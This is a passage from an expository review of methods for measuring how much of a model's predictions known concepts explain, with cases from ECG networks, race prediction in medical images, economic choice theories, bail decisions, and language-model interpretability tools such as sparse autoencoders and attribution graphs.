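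An R² of 70% still allows large errors for individual patients, because the typical error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variance. Here 29.8% of the variance is unexplained, so the surrogate's typical error is about 55% of what it would be if it gave every patient the average score. If the network's age estimates had a standard deviation of 13 years, the surrogate's prediction from the 245 measurements would typically differ from the network's estimate by about seven years.

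Attia and colleagues conclude that the networks mostly use features people recognise, and also find new ones that improve their performance. The first claim is a reasonable reading of the numbers, but the second doesn't follow from an output regression. They fitted the surrogates to the network's estimate of each patient's age, not to the actual age, so a surrogate loses as much R² for failing to copy a mistake as for failing to copy an insight. Comparing the accuracy of the network and the surrogates against patients' real ages would show whether the remaining 30% helps. Attia and colleagues list false associations in the training data as one possible source of that 30%, along with features that are hard to put into words and imprecise definitions of the known ones.

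Attia and colleagues also looked inside the networks, each of which reduces an ECG to 640 numbers before making its estimate. Many of the standard measurements could be reconstructed from a weighted sum of those numbers. Heart rate was the best reconstructed measurement in the age network, with an R² of 0.835, even though it has almost no relationship with age in these patients (R² below 0.001). A measurement can therefore be present in a network's activations without being useful for its task. Attia and colleagues take the finding as a sign that some of the features are natural to ECGs. But almost any rich summary of a trace might retain the heart rate, much as random projections retained most of the information in image networks. Repeating the reconstruction on an untrained network of the same design would help distinguish these explanations.

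#### Where the accuracy goes

Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, compared accuracy in stages, which shows where the gap comes from. They used about 1.2 million ECGs from 189,542 patients at a Boston hospital and 2.2 million from a Brazilian telehealth service. They trained a network to compress an averaged heartbeat into a short list of numbers, called factors, and to redraw the beat from them. A doctor can see what a factor does by raising or lowering it and watching how the redrawn beat changes, so nobody has to name the factors.

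They then predicted age, sex and death within five years from successively more restricted versions of the trace.

| What the predictor receives | Type of predictor | Age, average error in years | Sex, AUC | Death within five years, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ten-second trace | Deep network | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Averaged heartbeat | Deep network | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Averaged heartbeat redrawn from 80 factors | Deep network | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
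| The 80 factors | Small neural network | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The 80 factors | Weighted sum | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The error on age grows by 2.54 years from the top row to the bottom. The information lost in reducing the full trace to 80 factors accounts for 0.88 years of that, and replacing the small neural network with a weighted sum of the same factors accounts for the other 1.66. The same replacement accounts for 0.07 of the 0.10 lost on sex and 0.05 of the 0.11 lost on death. So even if every factor had a perfect name, at least half of the gap on age and sex would remain unless a doctor could also follow how the network combines the factors.

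Variation between beats is probably a minor part of the explanation for the missing 30% in Attia and colleagues' result. Their networks received ten seconds of signal, while most of the 245 measurements came from one averaged beat. But the table shows that in Patlatzoglou and colleagues' data, averaging the beats worsened predictions by only 0.1 years for age and 0.01 for sex, though these are different networks and different patients. Variation between beats matters more for predicting death, as one would expect if irregular rhythms are a sign of poor health.

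In the third row of the table, the redrawn beats differ from the originals by an average of 0.006 millivolts, and the correlation between them rounds to 1.00. Yet a deep network scores 0.03 lower on both sex and death when it is trained on the redrawn beats, so the compression removes something very small that helps prediction. Patlatzoglou and colleagues suggest pacing spikes, which a pacemaker produces, and tiny rapid fluctuations that often come from the patient's muscles. A pacemaker is easy to name and gives information about the patient's heart, but muscle activity may be connected with the outcome only by accident.

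A network's use of such detail seems fragile. A network trained on the original beats performed 9% worse on average on redrawn ones. One trained on redrawn beats did about equally well on both, and its predictions for the two versions had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.85 for the first network.

Patlatzoglou and colleagues note that their results contradict earlier studies, which had found that factors of this kind could match conventional deep networks. The choice of comparison probably explains some of the disagreement. On predicting death, the small neural network with 80 factors is 0.06 behind a deep network given the full trace, but only 0.03 behind one given the averaged beat. Research on such factors has continued in *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes* (Yeung, van de Leur and colleagues, 2025), which describes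 the ECGs of 41,927 UK Biobank participants with 32 learned numbers each, on the grounds that standard measurements omit subtle but relevant information.

*Using deep networks for scientific discovery in physiological signals* (Beer, Eini-Porat and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes a way to stop a network from learning a hand-designed feature that cardiologists already know, so that it has to learn something else. If a network that can't use wave widths still predicts well, it must be using other evidence. This is closer to an added-value test than to an output regression, because it measures whether the other evidence predicts the outcome. It doesn't show that the evidence is new to medicine, since the network may be using another known feature that nobody removed.

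### The label limits the possible gap

The size of the gap also depends on who supplied the labels. A network trained to copy radiologists' grades, like Koh and colleagues' knee X-ray model, gains little from learning anything that radiologists don't name.

A study by Pierson and colleagues (2021) changed the label. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they trained a network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported, using 25,049 observations of 2,877 people, and validated it on 11,320 observations of another 1,295. During training the network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists look for. The researchers were interested in the difference in average pain between racial or socioeconomic groups whose knees are equally damaged. In simplified form, this is d in the equation

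pain = a + b·severity + d·group

where "group" is 0 or 1. The value of d depends on how one measures severity. If it is smaller with the network's score than with a radiologist's grade, then the X-ray contains evidence about the pain of the worse-off group that the standard grade misses.

This is an added-value test. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses the study as a case of using machine learning to remedy a health disparity rather than merely to avoid causing one. On this view, the part of the network's judgment that the standard grade doesn't explain is useful because it could help patients whose pain doesn't match their grade get treatment they might otherwise miss. But reported pain can also be associated with features of an X-ray that have nothing to do with the knee, such as traces of the machine used at a clinic in a poorer area. A network could therefore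 do well on this test by recognising the clinic rather than the knee damage.

### Recorded race in X-rays

The clearest example of a large gap with no obvious medical content is predicting race from medical scans, a task with no clinical use. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. They treat race as a social, political and legal category rather than a biological one. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can identify a patient's race from a scan. The networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms, and they also performed well on data from other hospitals.

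The researchers then listed the variables that might give race away and measured how well each predicted it without the image.

| Candidate explanation | AUC using only these variables | AUC of networks using the image |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.91–0.99 |
| Recorded diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 | 0.91–0.99 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 | above 0.95 |
| Breast density (mammograms) | 0.54 | 0.81 |
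| Breast density and age (mammograms) | 0.61 | 0.81 |

All the chest X-ray variables together recover at most a third of the network's above-chance AUC, (0.65 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5). For mammograms, density and age recover about 35%.

Controlling for these variables made little difference either. Within groups of patients with similar body mass index, the AUC for identifying race was still between 0.92 and 0.99. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, it was between 0.91 and 0.95, depending on the racial group. When the researchers removed information about bone density, the AUC for identifying Black patients was still 0.96 in one dataset and 0.945 in another.

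Gichoya and colleagues also could not find where in the picture the information was. In most cases, one ninth of an X-ray was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. The network still did well on images filtered until no anatomy was discernible, and it beat chance on images of only 4 by 4 pixels. Adding noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72. The researchers could not identify any specific variable in the images that explained the result, although they say a combination of several could be partly responsible.

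The networks behind these numbers may be responding to how the pictures were made. That is at least as plausible as the usual inference, that they discovered a medical fact about the body that doctors have no word for. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated this with 298,827 X-rays in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*. They discarded the structure of each picture and kept only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. They could still predict race from these counts. The counts don't show the shapes of ribs or lungs, but they depend on the machine's settings, later processing, and the patient's build, which affects how much radiation gets through. The researchers therefore also examined body mass index, limited the data to a single make and model of machine, and controlled for the tube's voltage and exposure.

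Gichoya and colleagues had also considered equipment. Their networks did about as well when all the training images came from a single type of machine or a single hospital, and in two of the collections all patients were imaged in the same places with the same processes. This counts against an explanation based on one hospital's habits, but it doesn't rule out habits that hospitals share. If technicians everywhere adjust their settings to each patient, a network could learn from those adjustments, and a test at another hospital would not reveal it. Researchers have since examined other technical settings, including the patient's position during the X-ray.

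Heart ultrasound gave a different result. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos, including at another institution. Age and sex have well-documented effects on the heart's structure, which is a good reason to expect those predictions to transfer. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The experiments suggested that the networks predicted race through known variables that differ between racial groups in large populations. These variables seem to account for much of the prediction, and testing at a second institution was important for showing this.

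### Artefacts in disease models

Predicting race matters here mainly because networks that diagnose disease use the same images. If a diagnosis is more common in one group or hospital in the training data, any image feature that identifies that group or hospital will improve the network's accuracy on similar data. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes two such cases. Zech and colleagues found that models predicted pneumonia by learning where a chest X-ray had been taken, and models for COVID-19 learned to recognise the institution rather than the disease.

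Each of the three designs would have made these models appear to detect something new. The models would have beaten a predictor based on the patient's symptoms, the symptoms would have accounted for only part of the models' scores, and adding the scores would have improved a prediction that already used the symptoms. These results would have held within the hospitals that supplied the data, but they would not have shown that the lungs contained a sign radiologists had missed.

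Tests in new places are a safeguard, but they need to be large enough. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* tested Mirai on Mexican women and found a C-index of 0.63. (The C-index is similar to the AUC but takes account of when each cancer appeared.) It was 0.63 on one make of mammography machine and 0.55, barely better than guessing, on another. If that difference is real, some of what Mirai learned may be tied to the make of machine. But the 95% intervals, 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.7, are too wide to tell whether it is real.

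Haoran Zhang, a lead author of a 2024 follow-up to the research on race, gave different advice in an MIT report, saying that hospitals with enough data should train models on their own patients. This should make a model more accurate where it is used, but it doesn't improve the model's reasons. The model can still rely on that hospital's artefacts, without any drop in accuracy there to reveal them.

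Another check is whether a network's decision uses the information its activations contain. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) examines this with 230,697 chest X-rays of 60,518 patients from a Boston hospital and ten kinds of finding, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. The collection leans towards intensive care and emergency patients, and 60.5% of the X-rays were taken from the front with portable machines, which staff typically bring to people who are too ill to stand. A network that can recognise a portable X-ray therefore has a clue to how sick the patient is, but it may not use it. The age network, for example, contained the patient's heart rate but could gain almost nothing from it.

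## Models of human choices compared with known economic and social variables

Economists can sometimes estimate how accurate the best possible prediction of people's choices would be, because many people answer exactly the same question in a laboratory. If 179 students price the same gamble, their prices will differ, so no prediction based on the gamble alone can match them all. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for predictions from an X-ray or a heart trace.

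### Completeness of a theory

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use this to judge economic theories. A theory here is a formula with a few adjustable parameters that predicts what people will choose. Its completeness is

completeness = (E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_best)

where E_naive is the error of a crude rule such as guessing at random, E_theory is the error of the theory with its best parameter values, and E_best is the smallest error that any rule could achieve with the same inputs. To estimate E_best, they use a lookup table, which stores the average or most common answer to each question in one part of the data. They then test it on the rest.

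If the error is the share of wrong predictions, it equals 1 minus accuracy, and the formula has the same form as Yeh and colleagues' completeness score, though the terms stand for different things.

| Term | Theory of choice | Concepts in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Error of a crude rule | Accuracy of random guessing |
| Predictor under test | A formula that uses all the inputs | The best predictor found that uses only the concepts |
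| Top of the scale | The best rule for those inputs | The network's own accuracy |
| Usual reason for a low score | The formula combines the inputs badly | The concepts leave out information |

A theory and its lookup table use the same inputs, so a missing variable can't explain a gap between their errors. If the experimenters failed to record something that affects people's choices, it raises the error of both, and the measure counts its effect as noise.

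### Gambles, games and imaginary coins

Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to experiments on gambles, coin flips and games. The errors below are average squared differences for gambles and coin flips, and the share of wrong predictions for games.

| Task | Theory | Crude rule | Theory's error | Lookup table | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing gambles | Expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
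| Pricing gambles | Cumulative prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| First moves, games with no clearly inferior option | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| First moves, games where cooperation would pay much more | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 67% |
| First moves, games where one option is much better on average | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
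| Guessing the eighth coin flip | Best of two theories | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

In the gambling experiment, students in Zurich stated the certain payment they considered as good as each of 50 gambles. The crude rule predicts that this payment equals the gamble's average payoff. Expected utility theory adds one parameter for how the value of money changes with the amount. The best value was 0.98, and a value of 1 would give the same predictions as the crude rule, so the theory hardly improved on it. Cumulative prospect theory has four parameters and lets people misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. It removes 35% of the crude rule's error, which is 95% of the error that can be removed. The error that can't be removed comes from different people giving different answers to the same question.

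In the games, each person picks one of three rows in a payoff table, and the payment also depends on another person's choice. The cognitive hierarchy theory assumes that some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and more sophisticated ones reply to a mixture of less sophisticated players. For every game in the data, the theory predicted the row with the highest average payoff. In one game, the first row pays 40, 10 or 70, the second pays 20, 80 or 0, and the third pays 30, 100 or 60. The averages are 40, 33 and 63, so the theory predicts the third row.

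A rule that anyone could understand captures about two thirds of what is predictable in two of the sets of games. In the third set it captures 97%, because most people notice when one row is much better than the others. A theory's completeness therefore depends on the cases used to test it. A lender could raise the completeness score of its twelve variables just by testing them on clear-cut applications.

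In the coin-flip experiment, people tried to write sequences of eight flips that looked random, and the task is to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. Existing theories predict that people alternate between heads and tails too often. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) had estimated in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* that the best theory was 13% complete on this task and 15% complete on a second one, distinguishing sequences written by people from those of a real coin. The introduction to the 2019 paper gives 24%, but its results table gives 14%, which agrees with the errors. These estimates are rough because the theory improves on guessing by 0.0008, while its error has a standard error of 0.0007.

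### Known features that theories combine badly

Kleinberg and colleagues also asked whether the theories did so poorly because they ignored something important about the earlier flips or because they combined the right features in the wrong way. To find out, the researchers listed features that earlier work had named, such as the number of heads, how often the sequence alternates and the length of the final run. They then let a decision tree, which predicts by applying a series of tests to the features, learn how to combine them.

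| Predictor | Completeness, eighth flip | Completeness, person or coin |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing theory | 13% | 15% |
| Tree with 2 questions about arbitrary patterns | 20% | 10% |
| Tree with 2 questions about named features | 38% | 53% |
| Tree with 5 questions about arbitrary patterns | 34% | 18% |
| Tree with 5 questions about named features | 64% | 63% |
| Tree with no limit, named features | 93% | 81% |

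The bottom row is weaker evidence than it seems that researchers already knew nearly all the relevant features. Seven flips have only 128 possible sequences, and the tree could use 55 features and combinations of features. These were probably enough to identify almost every sequence, much as enough random concepts can reproduce a network's activations.

The smaller trees are more convincing. With two questions, the named features did about twice as well as arbitrary patterns on one task and about five times as well on the other. The comparison isn't exact, because a pattern is either present or absent, while a feature such as the number of heads takes several values. But a tree with only two questions about known features clearly beats the theories. This means that much of what the theories fail to predict comes from how they combine the features.

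Fudenberg and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to measuring how much a set of named concepts accounts for. They built lookup tables that used only part of the information about the first seven flips. A table given only the number of heads was 59% complete, and one given only flips four to seven was 36% complete. One easily named variable thus recovers more than half of what is predictable, provided the predictor may use it in any way the data support.

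A lookup table can also learn peculiarities of one experiment. In the 2017 data, 57% of the sequences began with heads, while both theories assume an even chance. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore tested the table on similar tasks with other symbols or lengths. The theories still achieved at most 20% of the table's improvement. The researchers found broadly similar figures in records of baseball umpires' calls and online rock-paper-scissors games.

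### When no two cases are alike

A lookup table requires many answers to each question. The coin-flip data met this requirement, with more than 160 sequences for each possible start. A lender will rarely see two identical applications, so a lookup table of loan files would have too few decisions per entry to be useful.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes the usual substitute for the best attainable error, which is the error of a flexible machine-learning algorithm. By that test, economic models are nearly complete in several laboratory settings, including the pricing of gambles with two or three outcomes and average rates of cooperation in repeated games. Liang cautions that the algorithms might predict better than the economic models if trained on more data.

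Using an algorithm in place of the lookup table can make a theory look more complete than it is, because the standard is too low if the algorithm misses patterns in the data. In Fudenberg and colleagues' results for games with no clearly inferior option, a collection of decision trees had an error of 0.45, compared with 0.41 for the lookup table. Measured against the trees, the theory's completeness would be (0.66 − 0.49) / (0.66 − 0.45), or about 81% instead of 68%. Every completeness score for a neural network has the same weakness.

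Even a correct ceiling applies only to the measured variables. Fudenberg and colleagues divided the students into three groups by their answers to five of the gambles, then predicted the answers to the other 45 separately for each group. The lookup table's error fell from 65.58 to 55.45, although the test cases differed. Prospect theory was 96% complete when fitted separately to each group and 95% complete without the groups, so the original 95% was no sign that a useful variable was missing.

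### Theories that could fit anything

A flexible enough theory will be nearly complete whatever choices people make. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether prospect theory matches behaviour well or is just flexible enough to reproduce the lookup table.

Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, sets out a companion measure from the same group of economists, called restrictiveness:

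restrictiveness = E[d(theory, f)] / E[d(naive, f)]

Here f is an invented pattern of answers, drawn at random from a set the researcher considers possible. The distance d(theory, f) is how far the theory is from that pattern after the researcher fits its parameters as closely as possible, and E is the average over many patterns. The score is 0 for a theory that can fit any pattern and 1 for a theory that does no better than the crude rule.

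Suppose two formulas for loan repayment are both 80% complete. Over a thousand invented patterns, the crude rule is off by 10 on average, the first formula by 2 and the second by 9, so the formulas' restrictiveness is 0.2 and 0.9. The second formula's 80% is more impressive, because that formula would have fit most other patterns badly.

The random-concept control for bottleneck models measures how well randomly chosen concepts predict the real outcomes. Restrictiveness complements it by measuring how well a theory fits invented outcomes. Both show how much of a score a researcher would get even if the concepts or theory captured nothing specific to the real outcomes.

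Cueva objects that the two measures often fail to settle which theory is better. If one theory is both more complete and more restrictive, it wins. But usually the more complete theory is also the more flexible one, and nothing in the framework specifies how much completeness is worth how much restrictiveness. He proposes a single criterion, the length of the shortest message that would convey the data to someone who knows the theory:

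L = −log P*(data) + log Σ P*(data′)

P*(data) is the probability the theory assigns to the data when its parameters are set to their best-fitting values. The sum runs over every data set that could have occurred, with the parameters refitted to each one. A theory that fits the actual data closely has a small first term, and one that could have fitted almost any data has a large second term. The theory with the smaller total is better.

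Cueva tested methods for choosing between two theories on simulated prices for 50 gambles. Both theories had two parameters. One was a version of expected utility, and the other let people misjudge probabilities while valuing money in proportion to its amount. Standard methods penalise a theory for its number of parameters, so they penalise these two equally. When expected utility had generated the data, those methods identified it only 48% of the time, and testing on held-out data identified it 68% of the time. The message-length criterion was right 99% of the time, because it gave the other theory a penalty of 5.12 and expected utility only 1.88.

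He also reanalysed data from the Zurich study that Fudenberg and colleagues used. Simpler models, in which people misjudge probabilities, did better on the criterion than fuller versions of prospect theory. So the theory with 95% completeness may get some of its score from parameters it does not need.

Another of his examples shows that a high hit rate can mean little. Each of 96 people chose one of eight possible plans for a game in which one player and then the other cooperates or defects. The best of five theories allowed three of the eight plans, and 55% of people chose one of those three. Yet a message that relied on this theory was about 7% longer than one that treated all eight plans as equally likely. When Cueva added a formula for how often people depart from the theory, the message became about 11% shorter than the one that treated all plans as equally likely.

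Message length has drawbacks as a criterion. It requires a probability for every possible answer, so the researcher has to assume how people make mistakes. Its penalty for complexity also depends on the experiment. For example, a theory about how people value money counts as simpler when the payoffs vary little. Message length is therefore better for choosing between two theories than for measuring what share of a judgment either one explains. Cueva defines such a share as the fraction of the possible shortening that a theory achieves, but calculating it also requires an estimate of the shortest possible message.

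### Judges and mug shots

The theories above start from a few inputs with clear names. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied decisions where one input was a photograph. Within a day or two of an arrest, a US judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the person will flee or be arrested again. The data covered 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from 2017 to 2020. Judges jailed about 23% of the defendants.

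They trained their models to predict what the judge did, not what the defendant would do. One model used the current charge, prior record, age and gender, and another used only the pixels of the mug shot. A combination of the two had an AUC of 0.780. The photograph alone had 0.625, so its share of the combined model's above-chance AUC is

(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 44.6%

Measured by R², the photograph accounts for 0.03 of the 0.11 that both models explain together, or 27.3%. The claim that a face accounts for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions comes from this comparison. But the two models together leave 89% of the variation unexplained, so the predictable variation is a small part of the total. The 44.6% also doesn't measure what the photograph adds to the written record, because a face usually shows the defendant's gender, which the record also contains.

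Even so, defendants in the top quarter of the photo model's predictions went to jail 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter, a much larger gap than the 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

#### How much the known features explain

Ludwig and Mullainathan then asked whether the photo model had only rediscovered what psychologists and economists already knew. They paid people online to rate the mug shots for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Other participants looked at pairs of real mug shots, matched on gender, race and age group, and guessed which defendant the judge had jailed. Participants earned money for correct guesses and learned the answer each time, so their guesses should reflect anything they could notice, even if they couldn't describe it. They were right 51.4% of the time.

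| Variables | Share of the photo model's output explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Gender | 19.5% |
| Gender, age and race | 19.9% |
| The same, plus skin tone | 20.4% |
| The same, plus the four ratings of character and looks | 22.0% |
| The same, plus people's guesses | 22.3% |

Nearly all of the explained share comes from gender. Decades of research on faces add about 2 points, and human intuition adds 0.3.

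This is an output regression, like the one on heart traces, so the 78% left unexplained could be a discovery or error. The researchers therefore also predicted the judges' actual decisions. The photo model alone had an R² of 0.0331, the known features (without the guesses) had 0.0162, and the two together had 0.0370. Adding the photo model to the known features more than doubles the variance explained, so a good part of the 78% is real information about judges.

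The share of the photo model that the known features account for depends on the measure. The features explain 22% of the model's output, but they recover 49% of its R² on the judges' decisions (0.0162 / 0.0331) and 69% of its above-chance AUC (0.586 against 0.625). The first figure measures how well the features imitate the model, and the other two measure how much of its predictive power they retain. These differ here, as they did in the loan example, so "22% explained" and "69% explained" could both be correct.

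#### How people named the rest

To find out what else the photo model responded to, the researchers first considered saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction. They tried one on a model that estimates age, and it highlighted almost the whole face. Such maps also don't show how a feature would have to change to alter the prediction.

A generative network trained on the mug shots produced realistic artificial faces. The procedure started from one of these faces and altered it step by step in the direction that most raised or lowered the predicted chance of jail. Each step had to stay within what the generative network could produce, because unrestricted steps soon lead to images that no longer look like faces. This produced pairs of faces that differed as little as possible except in their predicted chance of jail.

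The researchers showed the pairs of faces to people online instead of interpreting the pairs themselves, because they might have read their own theories into them. Participants guessed which face the model rated more likely to be jailed and received feedback, and their accuracy rose from slightly above 50% to nearly 70%. They then described the difference in their own words. A sizeable share described one face as tidy or clean and the other as unkempt, a feature the researchers call "well-groomed". A separate group rated real mug shots for this feature, and the ratings correlated with the model's predictions.

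The researchers then repeated the process with pairs that did not differ in grooming. People noticed wider, rounder or puffier faces, which the researchers call "heavy-faced". Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. The jailing rate differed between the top and bottom quarters by 5.5 percentage points for grooming and 7 for heaviness. Both features still predicted decisions when the researchers controlled for demographics and the older facial ratings. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not recognised these patterns.

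The two newly named features explain far more of the photo model's output than all the other variables combined, excluding gender, but those other variables add only 2.7 percentage points to the 19.5% that gender explains. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that grooming explains only a fraction of what the model captured, and that many other features probably remain. Their method can't find all of them, because it finds only features that the generative network can draw and people can describe.

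The names also help in deciding whether the unexplained part is legitimate, since judges might be reading real signs of risk in a face. To check, Ludwig and Mullainathan compared how strongly judges respond to predicted risk of rearrest with how strongly they respond to the face. If the face mattered only as a sign of risk, a one-unit rise in the photo model's prediction would have to go with a rise of 0.6963 / 0.6103, or 1.14 units, in the risk of rearrest. Among released defendants the rise was 0.61. Rearrest can't be observed among jailed defendants, but for the overall rise to reach 1.14, theirs would have to be 2.88, nearly five times as large. The researchers tentatively conclude that judges are making a mistake. If so, what the known features left out was mostly judges' bias, which the model made easier to find.

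### Checking a score from the outside

Ludwig and Mullainathan could test their own model on any face they liked, but someone examining a company's risk score usually has only a list of past cases, with each person's score and what happened later. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) train one transparent model to imitate the score and another, of the same type and with the same variables, to predict the real outcome. They then compare the two models variable by variable. Each model adds up a separate curve for each variable, so a person can see how much each variable raises or lowers the prediction.

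Suppose, in the lender example, that three missed payments raise the predicted chance of default by 20 points in the model that imitates the lender's score, but by 8 points in the model fitted to what borrowers did. The score then seems to penalize missed payments more than the repayment record justifies. Neither model alone would have shown this. Using the same kind of model for both also helps, because a distortion caused by the model's form is likely to appear in both and cancel out when the two are compared.

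Tan and colleagues applied the method to four public data sets, including loans from Lending Club, an online lending platform, and scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

The comparison can mislead if the company's score uses variables that are missing from the list, so the researchers proposed a statistical test for missing variables, based on the correlation between the errors of the two transparent models. Suppose the score equals x + z, where x is on the list and z isn't, and the outcome equals the score plus random noise. The model that imitates the score can only use x, so its errors equal z. The model that predicts the outcome has errors equal to z plus the noise. If z has variance 1 and the noise has variance 3, the correlation between the two sets of errors is 1 / √(1 × 4), or 0.5. If z were on the list, the imitating model would have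 no errors, so there would be no correlation to measure.

The test can be wrong in two ways. If z affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome, the errors are uncorrelated and the test misses z. The errors can also be correlated when no variable is missing, if the score and the outcome both depend on a combination of variables that the transparent models can't express.

Tan and colleagues tested COMPAS records published by ProPublica, a news organisation, and found that they probably lacked one or more key variables behind the score. If the recorded variables reproduce COMPAS scores poorly, the published file may have left out the answer to an ordinary question. The poor fit would not show that the tool relied on something nobody could put into words.

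## How much of a language model's computation can be put into words

Most of the measurements so far began with a list that somebody could write down, such as twelve loan variables, 245 measurements of a heart trace, or ratings of a face. A language model is a network that continues text by predicting the next token, a word or part of one. Nobody can list in advance the concepts it might need, because the same network finishes rhymes, answers questions about spiders and summarises loan applications. Researchers therefore either search the activations for recurring patterns and then look for words to describe them, or start from words and measure how much of the activations they account for.

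Without a fixed list of concepts, researchers can measure how much of the activations or the model's behaviour is recovered by the patterns a method finds, and how well people can describe those patterns. The most common scores measure only recovery.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

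x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_n(x)·d_n

Each d_i is a direction in activation space, called a feature. The number f_i(x) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training makes the copy x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most features at zero for any one token. A typical dictionary has thousands of features, with a few dozen active at a time.

Researchers usually report two scores. One is the variance explained, the share of the variance in the activations that the copy reconstructs. This is the R² of the heart-trace experiments, applied to a long list of numbers instead of one score. The other is the performance the model keeps when the copy replaces the original activations. Its usual yardstick is the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

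performance kept = (L_zero − L_copy) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the activations. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the copy and 10.0 with zeros. By this measure, the model keeps (10 − 2.2) / (10 − 2), or 97.5%, of its performance. Yet a rise of 0.2 in the loss means that the model typically gives the right token a probability 18% lower (e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82). The score is high mainly because replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss so much.

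Neither score depends on what the features mean, so shuffling the labels of every feature in the dictionary would leave both scores unchanged.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fits a linear model to predict the leftover error, x − x̂, from the activations, then splits the error into the part the linear model predicts and the part it doesn't. If the error came only from features missing from the dictionary, a linear model should be able to predict much of it, because a missing feature is a direction in the activations.

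The size of the nonlinear part was harder to predict from the activations than the size of the linear part, which suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features. The researchers also trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its target less well, and its features were harder to interpret. The interpretability test covered one autoencoder, with about 16,000 features and 60 active at a time, so it is early evidence. But it suggests that some of the error isn't made up of concepts that haven't been named yet, and that a bigger dictionary might not remove it.

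### Attribution graphs and their completeness score

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to describe the steps from a prompt to an output. A language model alternates between attention, which moves information from one token to another, and blocks that process each token separately. The researchers replaced those blocks with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the blocks' outputs from a few active features.

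For a small 18-layer model, the researchers' largest transcoder had 10 million features. With it in place, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, because the researchers tested only fairly hard prompts, those where the original model was right but gave the right token a probability below 80%.

To study a single prompt, researchers hold the attention patterns fixed and add back the transcoder's errors, meaning whatever it failed to reproduce. The result matches the original model's output exactly, but only because it includes these errors. They then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, active features, possible outputs and errors. Arrows show how much each node contributes directly to another. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so anyone tracing an output backwards has to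 stop there.

The model continued one prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote each word's first letter to features that promote "DAG". This is a good explanation in words of what the model did.

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens through features alone. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages, across nodes, the share of incoming influence that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, giving more weight to nodes that affect the output more.

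Suppose an output receives 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and that feature receives 75% of its input from tokens and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8, or about 78%. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, provides both scores. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a plan to calculate them for graphs about every US state and its capital.

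A graph's completeness score is a share of connection strength for one prompt, whereas Yeh and colleagues' score is a share of above-chance accuracy over a whole test set. The graph's score has no chance baseline and doesn't involve the correct answer, so it can be high when the prediction is wrong. Even a graph with a score of 100% wouldn't explain why the model's attention moved information from one token to another, because the method holds attention fixed.

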